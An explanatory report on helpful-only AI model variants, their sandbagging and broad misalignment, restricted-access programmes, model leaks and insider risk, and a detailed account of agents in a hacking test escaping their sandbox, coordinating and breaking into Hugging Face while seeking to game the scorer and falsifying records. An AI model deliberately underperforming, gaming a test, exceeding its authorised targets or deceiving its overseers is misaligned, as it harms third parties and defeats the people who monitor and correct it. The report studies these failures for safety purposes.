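Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed on a test, or "sandbagged", much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5, a fault that matters particularly for safety testing. The researchers gave the model a goal in the system prompt, followed by simple arithmetic problems and a document implying that a high score would get in the way of the goal. In its written reasoning, the helpful-only variant put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy.

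The ordinary model's lower sandbagging rate may reflect suspicion as much as honesty, because its reasoning often identified the exercise as a test and rejected the whole setup. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less. But helpful-only models are used mainly for testing dangerous abilities, and in this test a few lines of context were enough to lower the score.

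### Training a better one

The researchers did not know how developers had trained most of the existing variants, so they tried to reproduce the problems in Haiku and Qwen models they had trained not to refuse, and most of them appeared. The models gave some misaligned answers, generally more as training went on, and they often expressed regret for harmful answers, flattered users and ignored instructions to refuse. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with harmless data, the models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment, so the harmful examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, were probably the cause.

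Starting from a base checkpoint often produced more misalignment than starting from a safety-trained model. Someone who used similar training to finish a stolen base checkpoint might therefore end up with a worse-behaved model than if they had removed the safeguards from a safety-trained one.

The researchers then wrote a "constitution", a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and trained models on both conversations about it and harmful requests. In another version, they added synthetic documents based on the constitution. This approach, called character training, gives a model a consistent description of itself instead of only rewarding it for complying.

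Helpful-only models trained with synthetic documents still complied with harmful requests, but they gave fewer misaligned answers than other helpful-only models, expressed regret less often and were more likely to obey a system prompt that told them to refuse. To check whether the training had only hidden the misalignment, the researchers had the models answer harmful requests before asking them questions about seeking power. Misaligned answers became slightly more common in the models trained with synthetic documents, but remained much less common than in the other helpful-only models.

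The new models still often endorsed users' delusions, and they behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first. The models trained on synthetic documents had the most consistent character, but they also sandbagged significantly more than the ordinary models or the other variants. Some sandbagged even when the researchers had given them no goal, and mentioned an invented goal in their reasoning, such as getting deployed. The variant with the most consistent character may therefore also be the least trustworthy in a capability test.

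### OpenAI's milder result

OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o behaved much better than Jinx. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gave it 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned behaviour, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world, and classed 7% of its answers as misaligned.

The failures fell in a few narrow areas, and the researchers found no general hostility. In about half of the failures, a user asked a harmless question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide and gave detailed instructions. Most of the rest were lists of insults that nobody had asked for or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. OpenAI had trained the model to answer requests of these kinds, and the researchers think that this training also led it to give such answers to questions that did not call for them.

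Answering a troubled user this way is plainly dangerous to that user, but it is different from talking about taking over the world. The two studies also used different criteria. OpenAI counted malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a desire for more power alone. That rule would cover Jinx's criminal advice but would probably exclude many of the answers from Sonnet 4's variant, which expressed a wish for fewer restrictions.

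The difference between Jinx and GPT-4o is therefore real, and probably comes from how their makers trained them. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that the amount of misalignment varied with the source of the compliant training examples. Broad misalignment is a common side effect of removing refusals, but a developer can avoid much of it.

Further training can make a helpful-only model more misaligned. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on certain harmless answers written by people, its misalignment rose to as much as three times the original level, mostly in the same narrow areas. Training on deliberately bad advice in fields such as health or car repair made the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o broadly misaligned to about the same degree. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad advice,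 the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. A model without safety training may therefore be more easily misaligned by flawed later training.

### An unreliable tool, and an unreliable test subject

Anyone who stole one of these variants would get a capable model with unpredictable faults. It might occasionally refuse, as Sonnet 4.5's variant did. Its tendency to agree would be a bigger problem for a novice, because a model that endorses a user's delusions will probably also endorse a plan that cannot work.

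Anthropic saw something similar in its biological red teaming of Mythos 5.1, in which testers used a helpful-only variant. The variant offered optimistic plans and described real obstacles as unproblematic until someone challenged it. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that were guesses. Users who knew how to question the model caught more of these errors, while the others carried them into later work. Anthropic found some of the same faults in Mythos 5.1 itself but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant.

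This unreliability protects the public least where mistakes are easy to spot. A hacker can run code to see whether it works, whereas someone following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks before finding out, or never learn what went wrong. A few leftover refusals would not stop many people either. Most of the variants in the 2026 study complied with almost every harmful request, and a thief who holds the weights can train a model further.

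The same faults could make a dangerous model look safer to its developer than it is. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That is plausible for automated tests, where it can run several snapshots and keep the best score. It is less certain for red teaming and uplift trials, which depend largely on one variant, because each participant sees only the answers that variant happens to give.

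Sandbagging is harder to rule out than refusal, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Anthropic checked 1,000 Opus 4.6 test transcripts by having another model flag suspicious ones for a researcher to review, and found no explicit sandbagging. Two weapons-related tests with hardly any refusals still showed an unexplained drop in scores in later snapshots. After a brief investigation, Anthropic attributed the drop to harmless variation. It concedes that this kind of transcript check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

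Given the result of the arithmetic experiment, a developer should check a low score from a helpful-only model before treating it as the limit of what the model can do. The experiment does not show that any company has underestimated a model in this way, because it used an artificial goal and a planted document, and a normal capability test has neither.

### Versions lent to vetted customers

Anthropic and OpenAI also give selected customers versions of their models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Safeguards strict enough for the general public hinder security researchers and biologists, because these users ask for much the same help as attackers. The selected customers use the models on the companies' servers and do not receive the weights.

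| Version | What the company relaxes | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, for security | Cyber classifiers | Partners in Project Glasswing, mainly cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
| Claude Mythos 5, for biology | Biology and chemistry classifiers; the cyber ones stay on | A small number of life-science researchers, under the plan announced at launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Some biology safeguards, with cyber safeguards to follow | People and organisations that pass Anthropic's verification |
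| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI's system-level cyber guardrails | Vetted security users |
| Daybreak Red | Many of the model's trained refusals on cyber requests | Vetted users doing authorised security research |

When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the public version's classifiers block exploit development, offensive hacking in general, most biology and chemistry requests, and attempts to collect the model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic reported that its system handed requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users would see little difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

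The launch plan exempted security partners from the cyber classifiers and biologists from the biology classifiers. A criminal who took over an account from either group would still face the classifiers for the other field. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to help it find attacks spread over many requests. Such rules limit the damage if someone gains unauthorized access, as happened with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's earlier restricted model.

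Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September 2026, and they too have identical weights. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers still block work on exploiting them. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program and planned to add it to the equivalent cyber programme soon. Every Claude Enterprise customer can already use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes.

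Mythos 5.1 is not a helpful-only model, although Anthropic describes it in one passage of its system card as having no safeguards. Elsewhere the company reports that it refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. These refusals are built into the weights, which Mythos 5.1 shares with the public Fable 5.1. The two models are distinguished by classifiers outside the weights, so someone who stole Fable's weights would also have stolen the restricted Mythos 5.1.

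In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which some members of its Daybreak programme can use through Daybreak Red. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.6 Sol to find unknown software flaws and combine them into attacks. It also trained the model to refuse fewer high-risk requests that could serve either attack or defence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as Sol without OpenAI's system-level cyber guardrails.

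Removing the guardrails made little difference to what Sol would do. On OpenAI's own measure, Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Sol had the skill, since through Daybreak Blue it beat GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting of ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits. Its low completion rate on OpenAI's measure was evidently due almost entirely to its trained refusals, which only retraining removed.

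GPT-5.6-Cyber is therefore closer to a helpful-only variant than Mythos 5.1 is, though only for hacking. Nothing suggests that OpenAI loosened the model's refusals on weapons or other subjects. Someone who stole GPT-5.6-Cyber's weights would not have to train away those cyber refusals, as they would with Sol's.

To get into Daybreak, customers must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal commitments about how they will use the models. Since 1 September, each individual account has also needed a hardware security key. The Next Web names SpecterOps, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks among the early partners.

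Security researchers have lobbied for this kind of access. When the US government restricted Fable 5, about 100 of them signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a vetted group. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from the models' own behavior. Checks on account holders cover only some of the people involved, because Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and other companies may now build the Daybreak models into products and services for their own customers.

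## Models that reached people they were not meant for

Developers use identity checks and contracts to control who receives a restricted model, but these cannot stop an approved user, or someone who works for one, from passing it on. In the three best-documented cases, outsiders got the model through people the developer had chosen to trust, or through people connected to them. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and those of a model from the French company Mistral, nicknamed Miqu, leaked in 2024. In the third case, an access breach in April 2026, members of a private chat group used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

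### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta had only pretrained them, so they were base models. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that they matched or beat much larger models, including Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM, in benchmark tests. Meta gave the files to researchers it approved case by case. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that it also approved some government organisations.

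A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to one another without a central server, so nobody can remove the file by deleting it in one place. Someone also submitted a request to add the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

This leak happened in public, so Meta hardly needed to detect it. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but did not name anyone. The leaker could have been an approved researcher, a colleague who borrowed the files, or someone who got approval under false pretences. The spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness, and Meta said it would keep sharing its research. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but could not delete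 those on people's own computers.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, said that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because people who respected its rules still had to apply for access while any malicious actor could download the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the abilities of such models were largely unexplored, so each wide release gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous one. Guzman reported that advocates of open research thought the leak would push developers to build better safeguards.

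### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of Meta's LLaMA. They feared people would use it for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. They also doubted that "leak" was the right word, arguing that Meta had handed out complete copies with few protections and must have expected them to spread.

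The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had assessed the risk of the files reaching anyone else. They also asked whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered having researchers use the model on Meta's servers, where Meta could have cut off access, instead of downloading it.

To show how little restraint LLaMA had, the senators wrote that it produced a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused the same request. A single request is weak evidence, though, since LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests that Kissane and colleagues later sent it.

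The letter contains little evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. By June, people had used the model to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with their matches. The senators' other example was Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon took offline because it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca shows how quickly others could turn the base model into a chatbot, but it was not necessarily a result of the leak, since Meta had intended the files for academic researchers.

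Most of the serious abuses in the letter involved systems other than LLaMA. People had made pornographic fakes with Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, and had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud. The ChatGPT examples partly undercut the senators' case, because if criminals could already get that help from a model with safeguards, LLaMA added less risk than the letter implied. The senators' answer was that a company can respond to abuse and update a model it runs itself, but can't update copies that others have downloaded.

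Three months after the leak, the senators said it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA, but they cited no spam or fraud campaign that had used it. That counts somewhat against the predictions, since CyberScoop had judged the model able to produce spam and disinformation without further training. It does not refute them, because a fraudulent email isn't labeled with the model used to write it, and Meta could not see what people did with copies on their own machines.

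Any later harm is even harder to trace to the leak, because in July 2023 Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. From then on, fraudsters could get a newer model for free, and the leaked one added almost nothing to the tools criminals already had. One user in *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak. But Meta had favoured open research before the leak, and according to the senators its chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success, so Meta may well have published Llama 2 anyway.

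### Miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, the model's page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and testers were soon impressed. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the model scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Some people suspected a publicity stunt by Mistral, because the company often released models without warning.

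Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a different explanation on X. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2 as soon as it could use its full computing cluster, so that it could quickly offer a model to a few selected customers. The pretraining had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

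The customer's employee had leaked a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only 35 at half a byte, which a well-equipped home computer can hold. Quantising usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. Another user soon converted the copy back to an unquantised format and posted it. This could not restore the lost precision, but it made the model easier to train further.

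The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify where a file came from. Mensch did not say whether Mistral used the watermark to identify the customer. A watermark may deter an employee who knows about it and can help a company decide whom to stop trusting, but it does not stop people who already have the file from using it.

Mistral did little to stop the model from spreading. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to remove the model. A takedown would have achieved little. When one user asked Hugging Face to remove the files out of respect for Mistral, others replied in *Ethical issue(s)* that they would upload them again or share them by torrent.

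Unlike LLaMA, Miqu had been instruction-trained, so anyone who downloaded it had a working chatbot. It is unclear how much safety training it had, because Mensch's statement covered its origin and pretraining but not its refusals. Meta had published Llama 2 both as a base model and as a safety-trained chat model, and Mensch's mention of pretraining suggests that Mistral started from the base model. In that case, Miqu would have had only the refusals that Mistral taught it or that it had picked up from its training text. The leak therefore doesn't clearly show what happens when a version built without refusals gets out.

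Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported any harmful use. Miqu also gave criminals few new options, because in most early tests it did about as well as Mixtral, or better, and anyone could already download Mixtral, a Mistral model. The company probably had more to lose, because in some tests Miqu outperformed Mistral Medium, a newer model that Mistral sold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking. In Anthropic's tests, the model found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working exploits for some of them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the companies that could use the model under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders.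 Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations.

Anthropic had an interest in making Mythos sound formidable, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". But Mozilla provided outside evidence of the model's ability when it reported using the preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* notes that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly.

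Documents about Mythos, though not the model itself, had already leaked once. In March, Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement of the model in a data store that Anthropic had left open to the public.

The breach in April let outsiders use the model but did not give them a copy. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement. The channel's members collect information about unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of the company's services. The group combined that access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, and guessed where the model was.

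A group of users sent requests to Anthropic's AI model Mythos running in a vendor's environment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The article's headline, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, suggests a weight leak, but nothing in the reporting indicates that anyone copied the weights.

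Anthropic may have learned of the breach from journalists. Bloomberg reported it on 21 April, two weeks after the group got in, and the company said only that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access. By then, the group had been using Mythos regularly and had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. If Anthropic was monitoring that environment, either it did not detect the group or it detected the group and did not cut it off.

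The group's requests would have been easy to miss. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members asked Mythos for harmless things such as simple websites. They reportedly described themselves as curious. Tom's Hardware reports that they kept to simple tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them and end their access. As far as Bloomberg could establish, they had done nothing harmful with the model, though this was by their own choice.

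None of these accounts specifies which safeguards applied to the model in the vendor's environment. If Anthropic had loosened its filters there, as it later did when it exempted security partners from the cyber classifiers on Mythos 5, the group could have asked for exploits and probably received them. If the filters were on, the group had a strong model with much of its hacking ability blocked. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has not confirmed this. If true, it would make the breach considerably more serious, because an unreleased model may not have its final safety training.

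Anthropic could cut off access to Mythos because the model still ran on servers that the company or its vendor controlled. In late April, VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the group's access, how the group had got in, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. These questions were still unanswered when press coverage shifted to Anthropic's next releases.

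Anthropic expanded access after the breach. On 28 May, it said it would soon offer models with similar hacking skills to all customers, behind stronger safeguards (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). Days later it admitted another 150 organisations to the restricted model, bringing the total to about 200 (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). The new organisations came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications. Anthropic declined to name them, so outsiders cannot judge how well each controls its staff and contractors.

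### Partial weights at Fireworks AI

The closest incident to another weight leak happened in October 2026 at the hosting company Fireworks AI. On 6 October, Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. It began notifying customers the next day, and at first reported no sign that the intruders had accessed customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, intruders got into its development machines through a cloud provider that criminals had attacked the day before.

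Fireworks revised its account on 9 November. The intruders had also reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). "Incomplete" could mean that parts of the files were missing, in which case the models might not run, or that the models were only partly trained. UNN describes them as partially created, which fits the second reading better. A partly trained model can still work well and may lack some of its safety training.

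The intruders were probably after money. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. 林 links the incident to the resale of stolen access to AI models, which can cost a victim $100,000 a day. People in that trade want accounts and computing power, and may have come across the weights by accident. None of the three reports identifies the models or mentions anyone publishing them, so the case confirms unauthorised access to weights but not their spread.

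### Trusted people and outside companies

| Case | What outsiders obtained | Route | How the owner learned of it | Could the owner end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Complete base weights | Probably someone with approved access, or close to it | A public link | No |
| Miqu | Complete weights, compressed | A customer's employee | A public posting | No |
| Mythos Preview | Use of the model | A contractor's worker | Apparently from journalists | Yes |
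| Fireworks AI | Some customers' incomplete weights | Stolen credentials and a cloud provider | Its own discovery, then an investigation | Only the access, not any copies |

Nobody had to defeat the developer's central defences in any of the first three cases. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Mythos breach "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. For example, if 2,000 people each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on their access, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%.

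Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already, but he offered no evidence of a Chinese breach. The group's success does not imply one, because it relied on one member's job, and an intelligence service might not be able to get equivalent access.

The number of people trusted with a model matters less when they can only use it through a server. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because Claude ran on its systems. Meta and Mistral had given other people complete model files, and once a copy became public, neither company could do anything comparable.

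Even so, an owner can cut off an intruder's access only after noticing the intruder. In two weeks, someone could have used Mythos to search a good deal of software for flaws, and revoking access afterwards would not have taken back any exploits the model had already written.

### What the lack of recorded harm is worth

None of these cases led to a documented catastrophe, or even a well-documented crime committed with the model. People who think the warnings about leaks are exaggerated can fairly cite this record. The senators and several experts expected trouble from LLaMA, but the examples they could cite three months later were minor. Anyone who predicts disaster from a leaked model of similar strength should explain why the outcome would be different.

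The record is less reassuring about strong models, mainly because LLaMA and Miqu could do little. Even the newer Llama 2 gave participants in the MIT exercise invented facts that wasted much of their time. A lack of harm from such unreliable models is weak evidence of what would happen if people had a better one. Criminals also had good substitutes for LLaMA and Miqu. Mythos, by contrast, could do work that had previously taken experts months, and few attackers had anything comparable at the time of the breach.

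The Mythos case fills only part of this gap. It involved a strong model, but the outsiders were hobbyists who wanted to keep their access, so they had a reason to behave. Someone holding stolen weights would have no such reason, because no owner could see their requests or cut them off.

The three cases are also a small sample, and not a random one. Even if half of all such escapes caused serious harm, there would be about a one in eight chance that three in a row caused none. The public knows about LLaMA and Miqu because the leakers posted them openly, and about the Mythos breach because someone talked to a reporter. A government or criminal group that stole a frontier model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know that a copy existed.

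## Harm from safeguard-free models inside developers and test laboratories

A developer's own staff can misuse an unrestricted model without stealing it. Someone with permission to run a helpful-only variant could ask it for help with a crime, and it would probably comply. Models with reduced safeguards can also do damage when nobody has asked them to. Concern about insiders rests mostly on argument, but models acting on their own have already caused several incidents, the worst of which was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

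### Staff who misuse the model

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the most developed argument about insiders. They argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They use "advanced AI" to mean systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, hacking and other skills useful for taking power. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely plotters.

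Anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse an order or warn the public. If AI systems did the work, a leader would need far fewer people. The model's refusals would then be one of the last obstacles, and a helpful-only variant rarely or never refuses.

The plotters would also need better AI than anyone who might stop them. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, and Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs or government centralisation to reduce that number. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company might pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives, or officials overseeing it, could then reserve the best models for themselves, citing security or productivity. They could use these models to design autonomous weapons, hack the army's existing robots, plan propaganda or find gaps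 in a constitution.

Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate the size of the workforce this might provide. They cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI could match a person using no more computation than a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies at once. Even the low figure is comparable to the number of soldiers in a large army, but AI may not be that efficient by 2030.

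Among other measures, Davidson and colleagues recommend protecting "guardrail-free models" with security that works even against senior executives. This is unusual because a company's security heads normally answer to its executives. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose.

The 2025 paper that makes this argument says AI would need abilities far beyond those of the systems that existed then to raise the risk of a coup notably, and it makes no claim about how many people would attempt one. It considers the risk much higher if one company is well ahead of the others, though still serious if several are level. The argument is therefore a reason to restrict access to helpful-only variants before they become that capable, but it doesn't estimate the present danger.

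Even if a helpful-only model is not superhuman, an engineer or outside tester could use it to write malware or plan a fraud. They would have some advantages over someone who stole the model, since it already runs on suitable hardware and colleagues may expect their account to send dangerous requests. Restricting access to a few people reduces the number of potential abusers, but also the number of people who might notice abuse.

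Even careful companies have good reasons to grant unrestricted access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the Hugging Face break-in, gives an example. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with the investigators' work, so the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers. It also gave them a version that METR calls "rail-free".

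Poor monitoring would make an insider's misuse easier to hide. According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning used to focus more on employees' coding work than on research jobs. Someone who disguised misuse as research might therefore have escaped that check. Other security tools covered the research network, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of reasoning to training and testing.

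There appears to be no publicly known case of someone with authorised access deliberately using an unrestricted model to harm others. In the nearest cases, a customer's employee leaked Miqu, and a contractor's worker had access that let outsiders use Mythos Preview. Both involved a breach of trust, but neither model is known to have been used for harm as a result. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a company that caught an employee misusing a model might handle it privately, and misuse could go unnoticed when a tester's request for malware looks much the same as a criminal's.

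### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI switched off its misuse classifiers to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran in isolated sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal server.

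METR attributes roughly 95% of the agents in the break-in to an internal OpenAI research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5% to Sol itself, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things, and only a small number of staff used it.

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that it planned to release the model. A week later, it said that the model was a prototype it had never intended to release, and that it had since deactivated the model and encrypted its weights.

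The trouble began well before July, as OpenAI's technical report shows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run; staff on call decide that the run can continue |
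| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brings the server down; OpenAI finds that they had gained administrator control and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a flaw nobody had known about |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
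| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and took complete control of at least one production machine. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. One agent changed a private source-code repository, but the change never reached the software that customers use.

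The agents also used customer accounts at four other online services, using one service to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and was already reconstructing it with open-weight models when OpenAI got in touch.

On 19 July, agents also took control of machines on OpenAI's research network and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of the agents ran on a third model, an internal relative of Astra with different post-training. These agents found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI treats this incident as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows that the behaviour was not confined to one unusual prototype.

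### Why hundreds of agents joined in

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 of them discovered an improvised message board on the shared server. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

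OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents could already calculate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned a perfect score. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says they worked out the method in less than four hours.

The agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a second check would examine how they got the flag. OpenAI had not installed that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some thought that files at Hugging Face might reveal how it worked. The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they wrongly believed the check existed.

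The two explanations overlap. METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Scoring seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. METR says it did not have time to check these classifications closely.

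The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These reservations rarely changed what they did. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to manipulating a person. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

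Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent made a command appear to do something other than what it did. The investigators saw only small experiments of this kind, aimed at the automated scorer. They found little reasoning about deceiving people, though they could not rule out better-hidden attempts.

The harm might have been greater if the agents had kept going. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs.

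### Were missing safeguards the cause?

It is not entirely clear which safeguards were missing. OpenAI's disclosure says both models had "reduced cyber refusals". Its technical report says that Sol ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards, and that the models lacked the system prompts and automatic review used in OpenAI's products. METR's understanding is that neither model was helpful-only.

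"Reduced cyber refusals" could mean that OpenAI had only turned off the classifiers, or that it had also weakened the models' trained refusals. Sol normally refuses nearly all advanced hacking requests even without OpenAI's system-level guardrails, which would make it a poor subject for a hacking test. Either OpenAI had weakened Sol's refusals for the test, or Sol did not refuse because the tasks looked like an authorised exercise. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how much trained refusals help.

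OpenAI offers stronger evidence for some of the other safeguards. After the break-in, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned target during ExploitGym. It reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the system prompt and surrounding software of a finished product. That prompt tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

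OpenAI also ran records of the incident through its automatic review, in which a second model examines actions that need special permissions before they happen. OpenAI found that the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

OpenAI calls the experiments behind the hundredfold figure preliminary, and the wording "can fall" suggests a best case. One passage of its report attributes the result to the software around ChatGPT, while another attributes it to the software around Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The report does not give the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how often a protected model still misbehaves.

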